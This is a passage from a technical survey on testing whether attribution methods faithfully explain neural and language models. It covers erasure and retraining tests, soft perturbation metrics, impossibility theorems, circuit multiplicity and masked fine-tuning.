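Hooker and colleagues measured how large this problem can be for images. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a uniform colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

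Removing part of an input may disrupt text more than images. Lyu and colleagues note that removing one pixel barely alters a picture, while removing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical or meaningless. Even masked language models are trained with too few masked tokens to prepare them for erasure tests. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) reports that these models usually train with 12% or 15% of tokens masked, while erasure tests mask anything from none to all of them.

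Comparing the result with random deletions partly solves the problem, since those also leave gaps in the text. But some gaps do more damage than others. A method that happened to favour verbs would make more sentences ungrammatical than random deletion would, and could score well for that reason alone.

### Remedies that need training

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in both the training and the test images. For each set of altered images, they trained five networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. Because the networks were trained on images altered in the same way as the test images, a fall in accuracy should come from lost information. Across three large image datasets, the common methods of plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation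 did no better than random scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient estimates, did much better.

The drawback of retraining is that it tests a new model instead of the frozen one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. Their own test on artificial data shows that the original and retrained models can respond differently to the same removals. Each example had 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the answer. When the 12 uninformative features were removed first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining is misleading.

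But the original model may have used those 12 features. In these data, all 16 features share a source of noise, and a fitted model can use the uninformative ones to subtract it. Similarly, a person can weigh a cat by stepping on the scales while holding it, then subtracting their own weight, which is necessary for the calculation even though it provides no information about the cat on its own. ROAR shows whether the remaining data still contain the answer, but not how this particular model uses those data.

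Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that a better ROAR score need not mean a better explanation. They blurred the attribution maps of several methods before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the model because it uses none, yet a standard blur improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. In a simpler demonstration on photographs of birds, they removed half of each picture at random. Retrained networks scored 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. A randomly placed rectangle would therefore score far better under ROAR than scattered pixels, though neither depends on the model. Song and colleagues tested only images, so the size of the effect in text is unknown.

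Text poses its own problem because people often say the same thing twice. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies only on "great", a faithful method gives "liked" a low score. But after "great" is masked, a retrained model can get the sentiment from "liked", so accuracy stays high and the method seems to have failed. The paper's recursive version of ROAR masks a tenth of the tokens, retrains the model, recomputes the scores on the retrained model, and repeats. Once "great" is masked, the next model has to rely on "liked", and a faithful method will give "liked" a high score.

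Madsen and colleagues applied this test to four attribution methods, eight datasets and two kinds of model, a recurrent network with attention and RoBERTa. No method was consistently best, and how faithful a method was depended on both the model and the task. An auditor therefore can't choose a method just because it did well on another model. On the diabetes notes, gradients passed only the recursive version of the test. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and the results rarely justified it. They also warn that retraining would be difficult for large language models.

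*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* adds that retraining can leak the correct answer. Suppose a method tends to mask the last word of positive reviews and the first word of negative ones. The retrained model could learn to infer the answer from the position of the mask. Its accuracy would stay high, so the test would underestimate how faithful the method is. Madsen and colleagues propose masked fine-tuning instead, but that also changes the model's weights.

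Another approach is to train a model whose explanation is known in advance. In 2022, Bastings and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues independently did this by planting shortcuts in real datasets. As Lyu and colleagues describe the procedure, the researcher first gives every review a random label, so that its content no longer predicts the label, and then changes every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. A model that does better than chance on these data must be using the articles, and a good attribution method should identify them as important.

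Bastings and colleagues also found that the answer depended on the model and the task. The design gives the researcher something close to a true explanation, which ROAR never does, but only for a model trained on doctored reviews. A method that finds "the" in that model may still miss a subtler cue in a deployed one.

Both remedies can help a researcher choose which methods to try, but they can't show that an attribution of a fixed model is correct, because they test the method on different weights. The rule about copies applies here, and measuring how similarly the two models respond requires tests on the fixed model anyway.

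### Tests that leave the weights alone

An explainer who can only run the model can still check agreement on ablations that played no part in computing the scores, for instance 50 random deletions of several sentences each. For deletion $k$, let $\hat{\Delta}_k$ be the predicted change, which is the sum of the deleted sentences' scores, and $\Delta_k$ the observed one. A convenient summary is

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (\Delta_k - \hat{\Delta}_k)^2}{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}.$$

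$Q$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for an attribution that scores every sentence zero. Checking only the order of the effects can miss large errors. If the scores predict falls of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the real falls are 1, 2 and 3, the predicted order is correct but $Q$ is 0.19.

Lyu and colleagues recommend testing an explanation's predictive power. They consider the test most rigorous when the prediction is computed directly from the explanation, because a person or a second model making the prediction might guess the answer without using the explanation. The result of such a test holds only for the kind of deletion that the explainer tried. Scores that predict the effect of deleting half a document may be wrong about the effect of deleting one sentence, so deletions of several sizes are worth holding out for the test. Good predictions also do not show that the altered prompts were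 sensible.

To keep the prompts sensible, the explainer can replace words instead of deleting them. ReAGent, a method by Zhao and Shan, has RoBERTa suggest the replacements. If replacing "terrible" with "long" changes the model's answer, the answer depended on having "terrible" rather than "long". But a program that fills gaps well tends to restore what was missing. If "great" were removed from "The movie is great. I really liked it", the program would probably suggest "good" or "fun", and the model's answer would hardly change. "Great" would then look unimportant because the program could infer a similar word from the rest of the text. The replacements also take time. In a comparison by Huang and Chan, ReAGent needed 17.5 seconds for an average film review on an 8-billion-parameter model, while their own gradient method needed 0.32 seconds.

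With white-box access, the explainer can test an attribution by leaving every word in place and nudging its embedding slightly in the direction that changes the output most. Yin and colleagues proposed this in 2022, reasoning that a model should be more sensitive to nudges on important words. Lyu and colleagues point out that some words have many close neighbours in the embedding space and others few. A nudge of the same size may turn one word into a near-synonym and another into something unlike anything in the model's training data.

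Removing whole sentences or documents avoids most of these problems. Most models have seen many prompts with four search results and many with five, so removing one of five documents leaves a familiar kind of prompt. The claim by Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs that perturbation methods violate validity because their baseline is unfamiliar to the model is therefore too broad for cases like this one. If the answer changes when a document is removed, the explainer has good evidence that the model depended on that document, but not of which words in it mattered. Removing sentences is less safe than removing documents, because a sentence such as "He moved there in 1921" makes little sense without the one that says who moved and where. Documents can also repeat each other, so the explainer should try deleting them in pairs as well as singly.

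Planting evidence in a document can provide a known correct attribution without any training. The explainer adds an invented fact, such as "The warehouse code is 7143", and asks the model for the code. Running the model again with 8206 in place of 7143 shows whether the answer depends on the planted sentence. If it does, the attribution should rank that sentence near the top. ContextCite passed a test of this kind with planted instructions. As a control, the explainer can also plant a sentence on the same subject that leaves the answer unchanged, such as "The warehouse code has four digits". If this sentence scores as high as the one that states the code, the method may only be matching topics.

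This test uses the deployed model itself, whereas planting shortcuts in the training data requires training another model. But a code that appears in one place is an easy case. A model that classifies a film review may combine dozens of weak cues, and a method that can find the code 7143 may not be able to separate them, so failing this test is more informative than passing it.

Some of what looks like an effect is noise. If an interface gives slightly different probabilities each time, the explainer can run the unaltered prompt 20 times and compute the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the log-probability. A difference between two averages of $n$ runs then has a standard error of

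$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, a single run of each version gives a standard error of 0.28, so a score of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 16 runs of each version, the standard error falls to 0.07, and a score of 0.3 is unlikely to be chance. If none of the sentences in a 98-sentence prompt mattered, about five would still pass a 5% significance test by luck. The explainer can rerun the leading candidates with fresh samples to filter these out. Repetition reduces only random error, so it won't correct a score that is wrong because the model reliably misreads prompts with blanks.

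An auditor who has the weights can also replace them with random numbers in a copy of the model and recompute the attribution, which requires no training. The scores should change. If they stay the same, they cannot depend on anything the model learned. Lyu and colleagues consider this a sensible check, but an unfaithful method can still pass it.

All of these tests assume that the model processes altered prompts the same way it processes ordinary ones, and a provider could train a model so that the tests give misleading results.

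### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

Some tests are meant to make erasure gentler without training. They remove each word with a probability that depends on its score, rather than removing the top words outright. Zhao and Shan introduced two such measures in 2024. Huang and Chan found a flaw in them in a study of decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots.

Suppose that every token has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. In the sufficiency test, the software keeps the embedding of token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. In the comprehensiveness test, it keeps the embedding with probability $1 - s_i$. The software then compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the change. Call the distance between them $D_{\text{keep}}$ in the first test, $D_{\text{remove}}$ in the second, and $D_0$ when every embedding is zero. The measures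 are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}.$$

Higher is better for both, unlike in *ERASER*.

The test is flawed because the average score determines how much text is kept. A method that gave every token a score of 0.9 would keep about 90% of the text and do well on sufficiency, even though its scores didn't distinguish between tokens. Huang and Chan measured the size of this effect on IMDb film reviews, using Llama-3.1-8B. Grad-ELLM is their own method, and Value Zeroing blanks out one token's internal representation at a time.

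| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input×gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
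| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on sufficiency, ahead of every established method, because they kept the most words. Value Zeroing came last and kept the fewest.

To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method scores two words 0.81 and 0.09, another scores them 0.9 and 0.3, and the target is 0.6. The second method already has that average. For the first, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.9 and 0.3, so the two methods now get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each target, and use the area under the resulting curve.

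The correction changed the ranking. On the same film reviews, random scores fell from second place on sufficiency to last, and Value Zeroing rose from last to near the top. Grad-ELLM lost its first place on sufficiency, but it had the best average comprehensiveness across five datasets for Llama and Mistral, the two models in the main comparison, and for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

Grad-ELLM's lead is weaker than it seems. On one of the two smaller models, its average would fall to fourth out of nine without BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. On the other, it beats DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines, using the same measures that they report, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

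The BoolQ results also suggest that partly erased text confuses the model. On one model, every method had an average comprehensiveness above 1, and random scores reached 1.89. A value above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the output more than removing all of it, which is hard to explain by the importance of the missing words. Huang and Chan acknowledge that text with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text.

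On each of the three models, random scores also had a better average comprehensiveness than at least two established attribution methods. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only at targets above 0.5, but they can't tell whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it also discards the size of the scores. The two methods in the example become indistinguishable, although one gives the second word more than three times the score that the other does. A good result therefore doesn't show that the scores predict the effect of a deletion.

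### When methods disagree

The best method also depends on the test. When Huang and Chan deleted top-ranked words and counted how often the answer flipped, Value Zeroing did best on the smaller Llama and attention did best on Mistral. When they started from an empty text and put the top-ranked words back, DeepLIFT and saliency did best. Grad-ELLM, which did best on soft comprehensiveness, did slightly worse than several others here. Huang and Chan attribute this to its scores being close together, so that a little noise can change the order of the words.

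Attribution methods disagreed on a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM ranked the whole phrase in its top tenth of tokens, while other methods tended to pick out "positive" or a word near it. A reader shown only "positive" might think the model had misread the review. The full phrase is more plausible to a person, but the example doesn't show which explanation is true of the model.

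The same limitation applies to Jain and Wallace's finding that attention, gradients and leave-one-out correlate weakly. *Order in the Court* repeated the comparison and also found little correlation. These results show that the methods are not interchangeable, but they don't show which of them is wrong. Two methods can disagree when both are right, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do about "bad" in "not bad".

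An explainer can often decide between attributions by turning their scores into predictions and testing them. If one method implies that deleting the third paragraph of a contract would lower the log-probability of the model's answer by 2, and another implies no change, the explainer can delete the paragraph and measure the change. If the log-probability falls by 1.9, the first method was right about that deletion, even if the second does better on every benchmark.

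## What do the impossibility proofs rule out?

Deleting a paragraph from a prompt and measuring the change in the model's output answers one question about that prompt. Most users would rather skip this test and infer the model's behaviour from attribution scores, for instance by assuming that a word with a score of zero doesn't matter. Several mathematical results show when such inferences can fail. Each depends on assumptions that language models meet to varying degrees.

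### Two models with the same score

The most direct result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024. They treat the use of an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose that a bank's model $f$ gives a loan applicant with an income of 50 (in thousands) a logit for approval, and she wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. Near 50, the logit either rises with income or falls. She sees only the attribution $\Phi(f)$ and has to decide between the two. Let $h(\Phi(f))$ be the probability that she decides on "falls". Her specificity is her chance of being right about a model that rises, and her sensitivity is her chance of being right about one that falls, both in the worst case:

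$$\text{spec} = \inf_{f \text{ rises}} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{sens} = \inf_{f \text{ falls}} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Here "inf" means the lowest value over all such models. If she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin, both would be 0.5, for a total of 1. Any other way of guessing gives the same total.

The theorem covers attributions with two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline,

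$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is a random draw from the baseline, or always the same input if the baseline is a single point. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the feature varies continuously, that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich. It has to include models that behave in either way near $x$ and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Under these assumptions,

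$$\text{spec} + \text{sens} \le 1,$$

so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a guess.

The proof constructs two models with equal scores and opposite behaviour. In this simple version, both models ignore everything except income, and the baseline is an income of zero:

| Income | 0 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit in model A | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Logit in model B | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

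By completeness, income scores $3 - 1 = 2$ in both models, so the applicant decides on "falls" with the same probability $r$ for each. She is right about model A with probability $1 - r$ and about model B with probability $r$, and these add up to 1. Income can also score differently in two models where a raise helps equally. If a model matches A between 45 and 55 but gives a logit of 3 at zero income, its income score is zero.

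A worst case could be a model that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages over random models. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, they proved that, for certain baselines, the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have different signs more than a quarter of the time. For example, the slope of $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$ is 1, but the score is −0.64 if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability.

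They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and measured how the output changed. For almost every dataset, Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to chance at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. The failure therefore extends beyond contrived models, though none of the datasets contained text.

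### From incomes to words

A word is either in the prompt or not, whereas an income can take many values. Bilodeau and colleagues write that they could extend the proof to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but they don't do so.

The conclusion doesn't hold for a prompt with only one part that can be present or blank, because completeness makes that part's score equal to the effect of blanking it. But the problem returns with two words. For example, a classifier's sentiment logit might be 0 with neither word, 3 with "not" alone, 2 with "bad" alone and 1 with both. Its Shapley values are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the same as for the earlier "not bad" classifier. But deleting "bad" from "not bad" raises this classifier's logit by 2, whereas it lowered the earlier classifier's logit by 2.

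The theorem's setting fits integrated gradients more closely, because they work on embeddings, which are continuous. But the theorem then concerns small changes to one number in an embedding, which few users ask about.

### What the theorem permits

The theorem rules out inferring from Shapley values or integrated gradients alone what a change to the input would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Those rules may have had no effect, but one can't conclude that from the Shapley values alone.

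The scores themselves are still correct. For example, a Shapley value of 0 for "bad" is a true statement about an average. The theorem also doesn't cover methods without completeness, such as the gradient and leave-one-out. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of deleting a feature.

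Their advice is to define the question first and then query the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often removing the word "Woman" flips a hiring model's recommendation. The auditor has to choose a population of résumés, decide what replaces the word, and define a flip. The next step is to draw $n$ résumés at random, run each one with and without the word, and compute the share $\hat{p}$ that flip. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this share is far from the true share $p$:

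$$P\bigl(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. To estimate the share within 0.05, the auditor therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 737.8,$$

or 738 independent résumés and 1,476 runs. If 89 of them flip, the estimate is 12%, and the true rate is probably between 7% and 17%. The number of résumés doesn't depend on how large the model is or how long the résumés are.

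That figure is also cautious, since the usual approximation by a normal distribution gives 385. An estimate within 0.01 takes far more résumés, 18,445 by Hoeffding's inequality. Testing more features increases the number much less. For 95% confidence that the estimates for ten features are all within 0.05, 1,199 résumés are enough, though each now needs eleven runs.

The inequality requires independent samples. If all 738 résumés come from one recruitment agency, the result describes only that agency's applicants. The result is also a rate, so it doesn't show whether the word mattered for a particular applicant, though checking that takes only two runs.

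Questions about combinations of features take far more runs to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether small changes to ten features, made together, can move the output by more than 1%. Each feature can change by up to 5%, and the output can change no faster than the input. By their formula, a random combination reveals the effect with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000, so they estimate that detecting it 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. The same formula gives five runs for a single feature. The 20,000 figure is optimistic because the formula assumes that the combinations that matter lie away from the edges of the tested range. If they lie in a corner, a random combination could hit them a thousand times less often.

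### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods have more in common than they seem to. LIME, leave-one-out, gradients, integrated gradients and a common version of Shapley values all fit a linear formula $g$ to the model $f$ in some neighbourhood of the input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

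$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of allowed formulas, $\mathcal{Z}$ describes the random changes $\xi$ to the input $x_0$, and $\ell$ measures the error. The methods differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. For example, leave-one-out removes one part of the text, while gradients use tiny changes. Two methods can give different results for the same prompt because they describe different changes to it.

Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any allowed formula can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least $d$. Han and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. It holds because every allowed formula has an error of at least $d$ on some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that input. For "not bad", $d$ is 1, because every linear formula has an error of at least 1 on one of the four versions.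 The leave-one-out scores are exact when one word is removed but off by 4 when both are removed.

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes almost nothing about the model or the measure of error, so its conclusion is weak. The bad neighbourhood may contain only texts that nobody cares about. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues is more troubling because the failure occurs in the region the user asked about. If the model is one of the allowed formulas, $d$ is zero and the no-free-lunch theorem rules out nothing.

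Han and colleagues also tested the methods on networks that predict life expectancy and credit risk. Methods that switch features off did best when the test zeroed features, and gradients did best when the test added noise. The choice of test can determine which method scores best, much as deletion tests favoured LIME in the *ERASER* benchmark. An explainer who publishes scores should state which changes the scores cover, such as deletions of up to three sentences.

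### Transformers are not additive

Linear scores would still work well if language models were roughly additive, with each token adding a fixed amount to the logit. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers cannot work this way. If "perfect" adds 1.5 to the logit in an additive model, then writing it twice adds 3 and writing it ten times adds 15. In a transformer, each attention layer takes a weighted average. The average of identical items is the same however many there are, so the transformer gives "perfect" and "perfect perfect" the same logit. Adding layers doesn't change this. The only exceptions are transformers whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

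The proof leaves out position embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position in a real transformer. In principle, a model could use them to count tokens and undo the averaging. Leemann and colleagues argue that models of realistic size couldn't learn to do so for all texts. They also trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with position embeddings, on artificial reviews in which each word contributed a fixed amount. When they repeated "perfect", the models' outputs hardly changed. A simple network without attention learned the rule well.

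Leemann and colleagues conclude that additive scores cannot describe transformers accurately, which is more than they prove. Their theorem compares additive models with transformers on all texts of all lengths, but an attribution only has to describe variations of one text. In their own deletion tests on film reviews, Shapley values did as well on average as the best version of the alternative they propose.

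That alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two scores. The value $v$ is the token's effect on its own, and the importance $s$ determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

SLALOM scores a text by taking a weighted average of its tokens' values. If "bad" has a value of −2, "the" has a value of 1, and "bad" counts three times as much, the score is $(3 \times (-2) + 1)/4 = -1.25$, so "the" dilutes the effect of "bad". When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. But a weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest values, so SLALOM cannot capture how one word reverses another. If "not" has a value of −1 and "bad" a value of −2, it cannot give "not bad" a positive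 score.

### Many circuits in one network

Explanations of a model's internals have a different problem, which is that the usual tests may not single out one explanation. To investigate this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

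When each circuit was run on its own, without the rest of the network, 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. Each of the 85 could be interpreted as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. A search in the opposite direction started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose states matched the algorithms' steps, even when those states were changed. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

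When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but think anyone who claims so should show why the problem would disappear.

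The counts make the problem look worse than it is. "Exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations. And all 85 circuits may be able to do the job alone without contradicting one another. Whether the full network relies on a particular circuit is a separate question, and answering it requires disabling that circuit while leaving the rest in place.

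Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require researchers to justify leaving a component out. They also consider whether uniqueness is necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A user who needs to predict or control a model could likewise accept any circuit that passes the relevant tests, as long as nobody presents it as the only one.

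### Equally accurate models

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Suppose a bank trains two equally accurate loan models, one that depends on income and one that depends on postcode. Their explanations disagree, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, so one might conclude that neither is worth much.

This doesn't follow if the question is about one fixed model. If the bank used the income model to reject an applicant, raising her income in the input changes that model's logit by a definite amount, whatever the other model would do. Anyone with access to the model can measure the change, and this is easier with a frozen model because its weights stay the same between measurements.

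The argument is much stronger against using an explanation to learn about the world. The income model's attribution doesn't show that income makes people repay loans, since the postcode model predicts repayment just as well without using income.

### What training can change

Some of these limits depend on how little the user knows about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this by starting with the set of functions the model could be, given what the user already knows. Learning the prediction for one input rules out some of these functions, and an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is also less complex, as measured by how well its functions could fit random noise.

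If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative in this sense, because the function could bend immediately afterwards. The same is true of Shapley values if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative for simple enough models, which means trees of limited depth for Shapley values and functions with small slopes and little curvature for gradients. If the curvature is at most $M$, then

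$$|f(x+t) - f(x) - f'(x)\,t| \le \frac{M t^2}{2}.$$

If the slope is 3 and the curvature is at most $M = 2$, a step of 0.5 changes the output by 1.5, give or take 0.25. Without a limit on the curvature, we can't infer anything about that change from the slope. The proofs are for tabular data, so they don't apply directly to text.

A developer can therefore make explanations more informative by training a restricted model and telling users about the restriction. For a frozen model, Günther and colleagues suggest supplying an explanation with evidence that it holds throughout a neighbourhood. The held-out deletions from the previous section could provide such evidence for the kinds of deletion that the explainer samples.

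Restricting the class of models avoids the impossibility proofs only if the restriction suits the explanation method. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their construction also works for models with limited slopes, so training a model to respond smoothly doesn't exempt Shapley values or integrated gradients from the proof, but making the model additive does. The last step of Steerling-8B adds up the contributions of its concepts, so a linear formula describes changes to those contributions exactly. For that step, $d$ is zero in the no-free-lunch theorem, and the class of models is too simple for the construction with equal scores.

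However, the part of Steerling-8B that maps words to concepts is still a transformer, and its attention layers compute weighted averages. Training with blanks makes inputs with deleted words resemble the training data, but the effect of deleting several words together still need not equal the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

It is also unclear whether training a model to be explained would reduce the number of valid circuits. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs cite a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues when they criticise post hoc tools for explaining models that were never trained to support the explanation. The paper's "exclusive or" experiments support a narrower claim, that many circuits pass common tests. Méloux and colleagues trained none of those networks to be explained, so they could not compare them with networks that were. When they trained a network on several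 logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to four gates.

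## What does fine-tuning for explanation add to a pretrained model?

Fine-tuning can give a pretrained model some of what explainers of frozen models lack, such as a blank that the model has been trained to handle. A developer who wants better explanations therefore doesn't have to train a restricted model from scratch. The explanations describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original, which doesn't matter if the developer deploys the fine-tuned model.

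### Masked fine-tuning

Classifiers usually handle blanks badly. Even if a model met masked words in pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning contains none, so the model may forget what a mask means. Madsen and colleagues, in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, put masks into the fine-tuning itself. For each batch of training texts, they:

1. leave half of the texts unchanged;
2. draw a random masking rate between 0% and 100% for each of the other texts;
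3. mask each token of that text with a probability equal to the rate;
4. train the model to give the correct label for all the texts, masked or not.

They also keep a masked and an unmasked copy of the validation data and use both to decide which stage of training produced the best model.

A review with 90% of its words masked may contain no evidence for either label. The model can then do no better than learn how probable each label is given the remaining words. Training therefore pushes the model to treat a mask as a word whose identity is unknown, which is a reasonable meaning for a blank.

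Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 355 million parameters, on 16 classification datasets. The tasks included judging sentiment and grammar, recognising paraphrases, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions. When they masked half of the texts during fine-tuning, average accuracy on unmasked text was no lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy fell when they masked every text.

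Training with this method took up to about twice as many passes through the data. It was also unstable on two artificial question-answering datasets, where the larger model failed to learn in as many as three runs out of five. The reported average leaves out the failed runs, so "no loss of accuracy" applies only to the runs that worked.

### Testing whether masked text is familiar

One check is to mask every token, which leaves only the length of the text. A model should then do at least as well as always predicting the most common label. The models did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning and roughly matched it after masked fine-tuning.

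Partly masked texts are harder to check, because nobody knows how accurate the model should be on them. For these, Madsen and colleagues used MaSF, a statistical test that Matan and colleagues had developed for images. It looks for activations outside the range that the model produces on randomly masked validation texts:

1. For each number in the hidden states of a layer, take the largest value over all tokens in the text.
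2. Compare it with the same quantity for the validation texts. If few of them had a value that extreme, the p-value is low.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer, then across layers, then across all the texts in the test set.

Combining them properly matters because a model has thousands of such numbers, and some will look unusual by chance. Within a layer, the test sorts the $N$ p-values from the smallest, $q_1$, to the largest, $q_N$, and computes

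$$\min_i \frac{N q_i}{i}.$$

For p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.5, the result is 0.03, so a small p-value is weaker evidence when it is the smallest of three.

Attribution methods select words by importance, not at random, so Madsen and colleagues ran the test on texts masked according to each method. These texts passed in almost all cases after masked fine-tuning, but often failed after ordinary fine-tuning. Even with masked fine-tuning, a few datasets failed when every token was masked, which Madsen and colleagues blame on the validation data containing hardly any fully masked texts.

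Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can detect unfamiliar activations but, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, can't prove that activations are familiar. It also doesn't measure the model's answers, so a model could pass and still respond oddly to masks. Comparing the effect of a mask with that of ordinary replacement words would be a useful further check.

### Measurable but not necessarily faithful

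With a model that handles masks, Madsen and colleagues can run their recursive test without retraining. After masking each tenth of the tokens, they compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy after random masking. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for the smaller RoBERTa. Higher is better, and zero means no better than random. Signed scores distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it, while unsigned scores give only the size of the effect.

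| Attribution method | Film-review sentences | Matching questions to answers | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 55.7 | 21.2 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 46.1 | 26.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 24.4 | 9.6 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 14.0 | 5.3 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| Gradient, unsigned | 12.2 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
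| Input×gradient, unsigned | 7.1 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| Input×gradient, signed | −3.7 | −3.7 | −1.3 |

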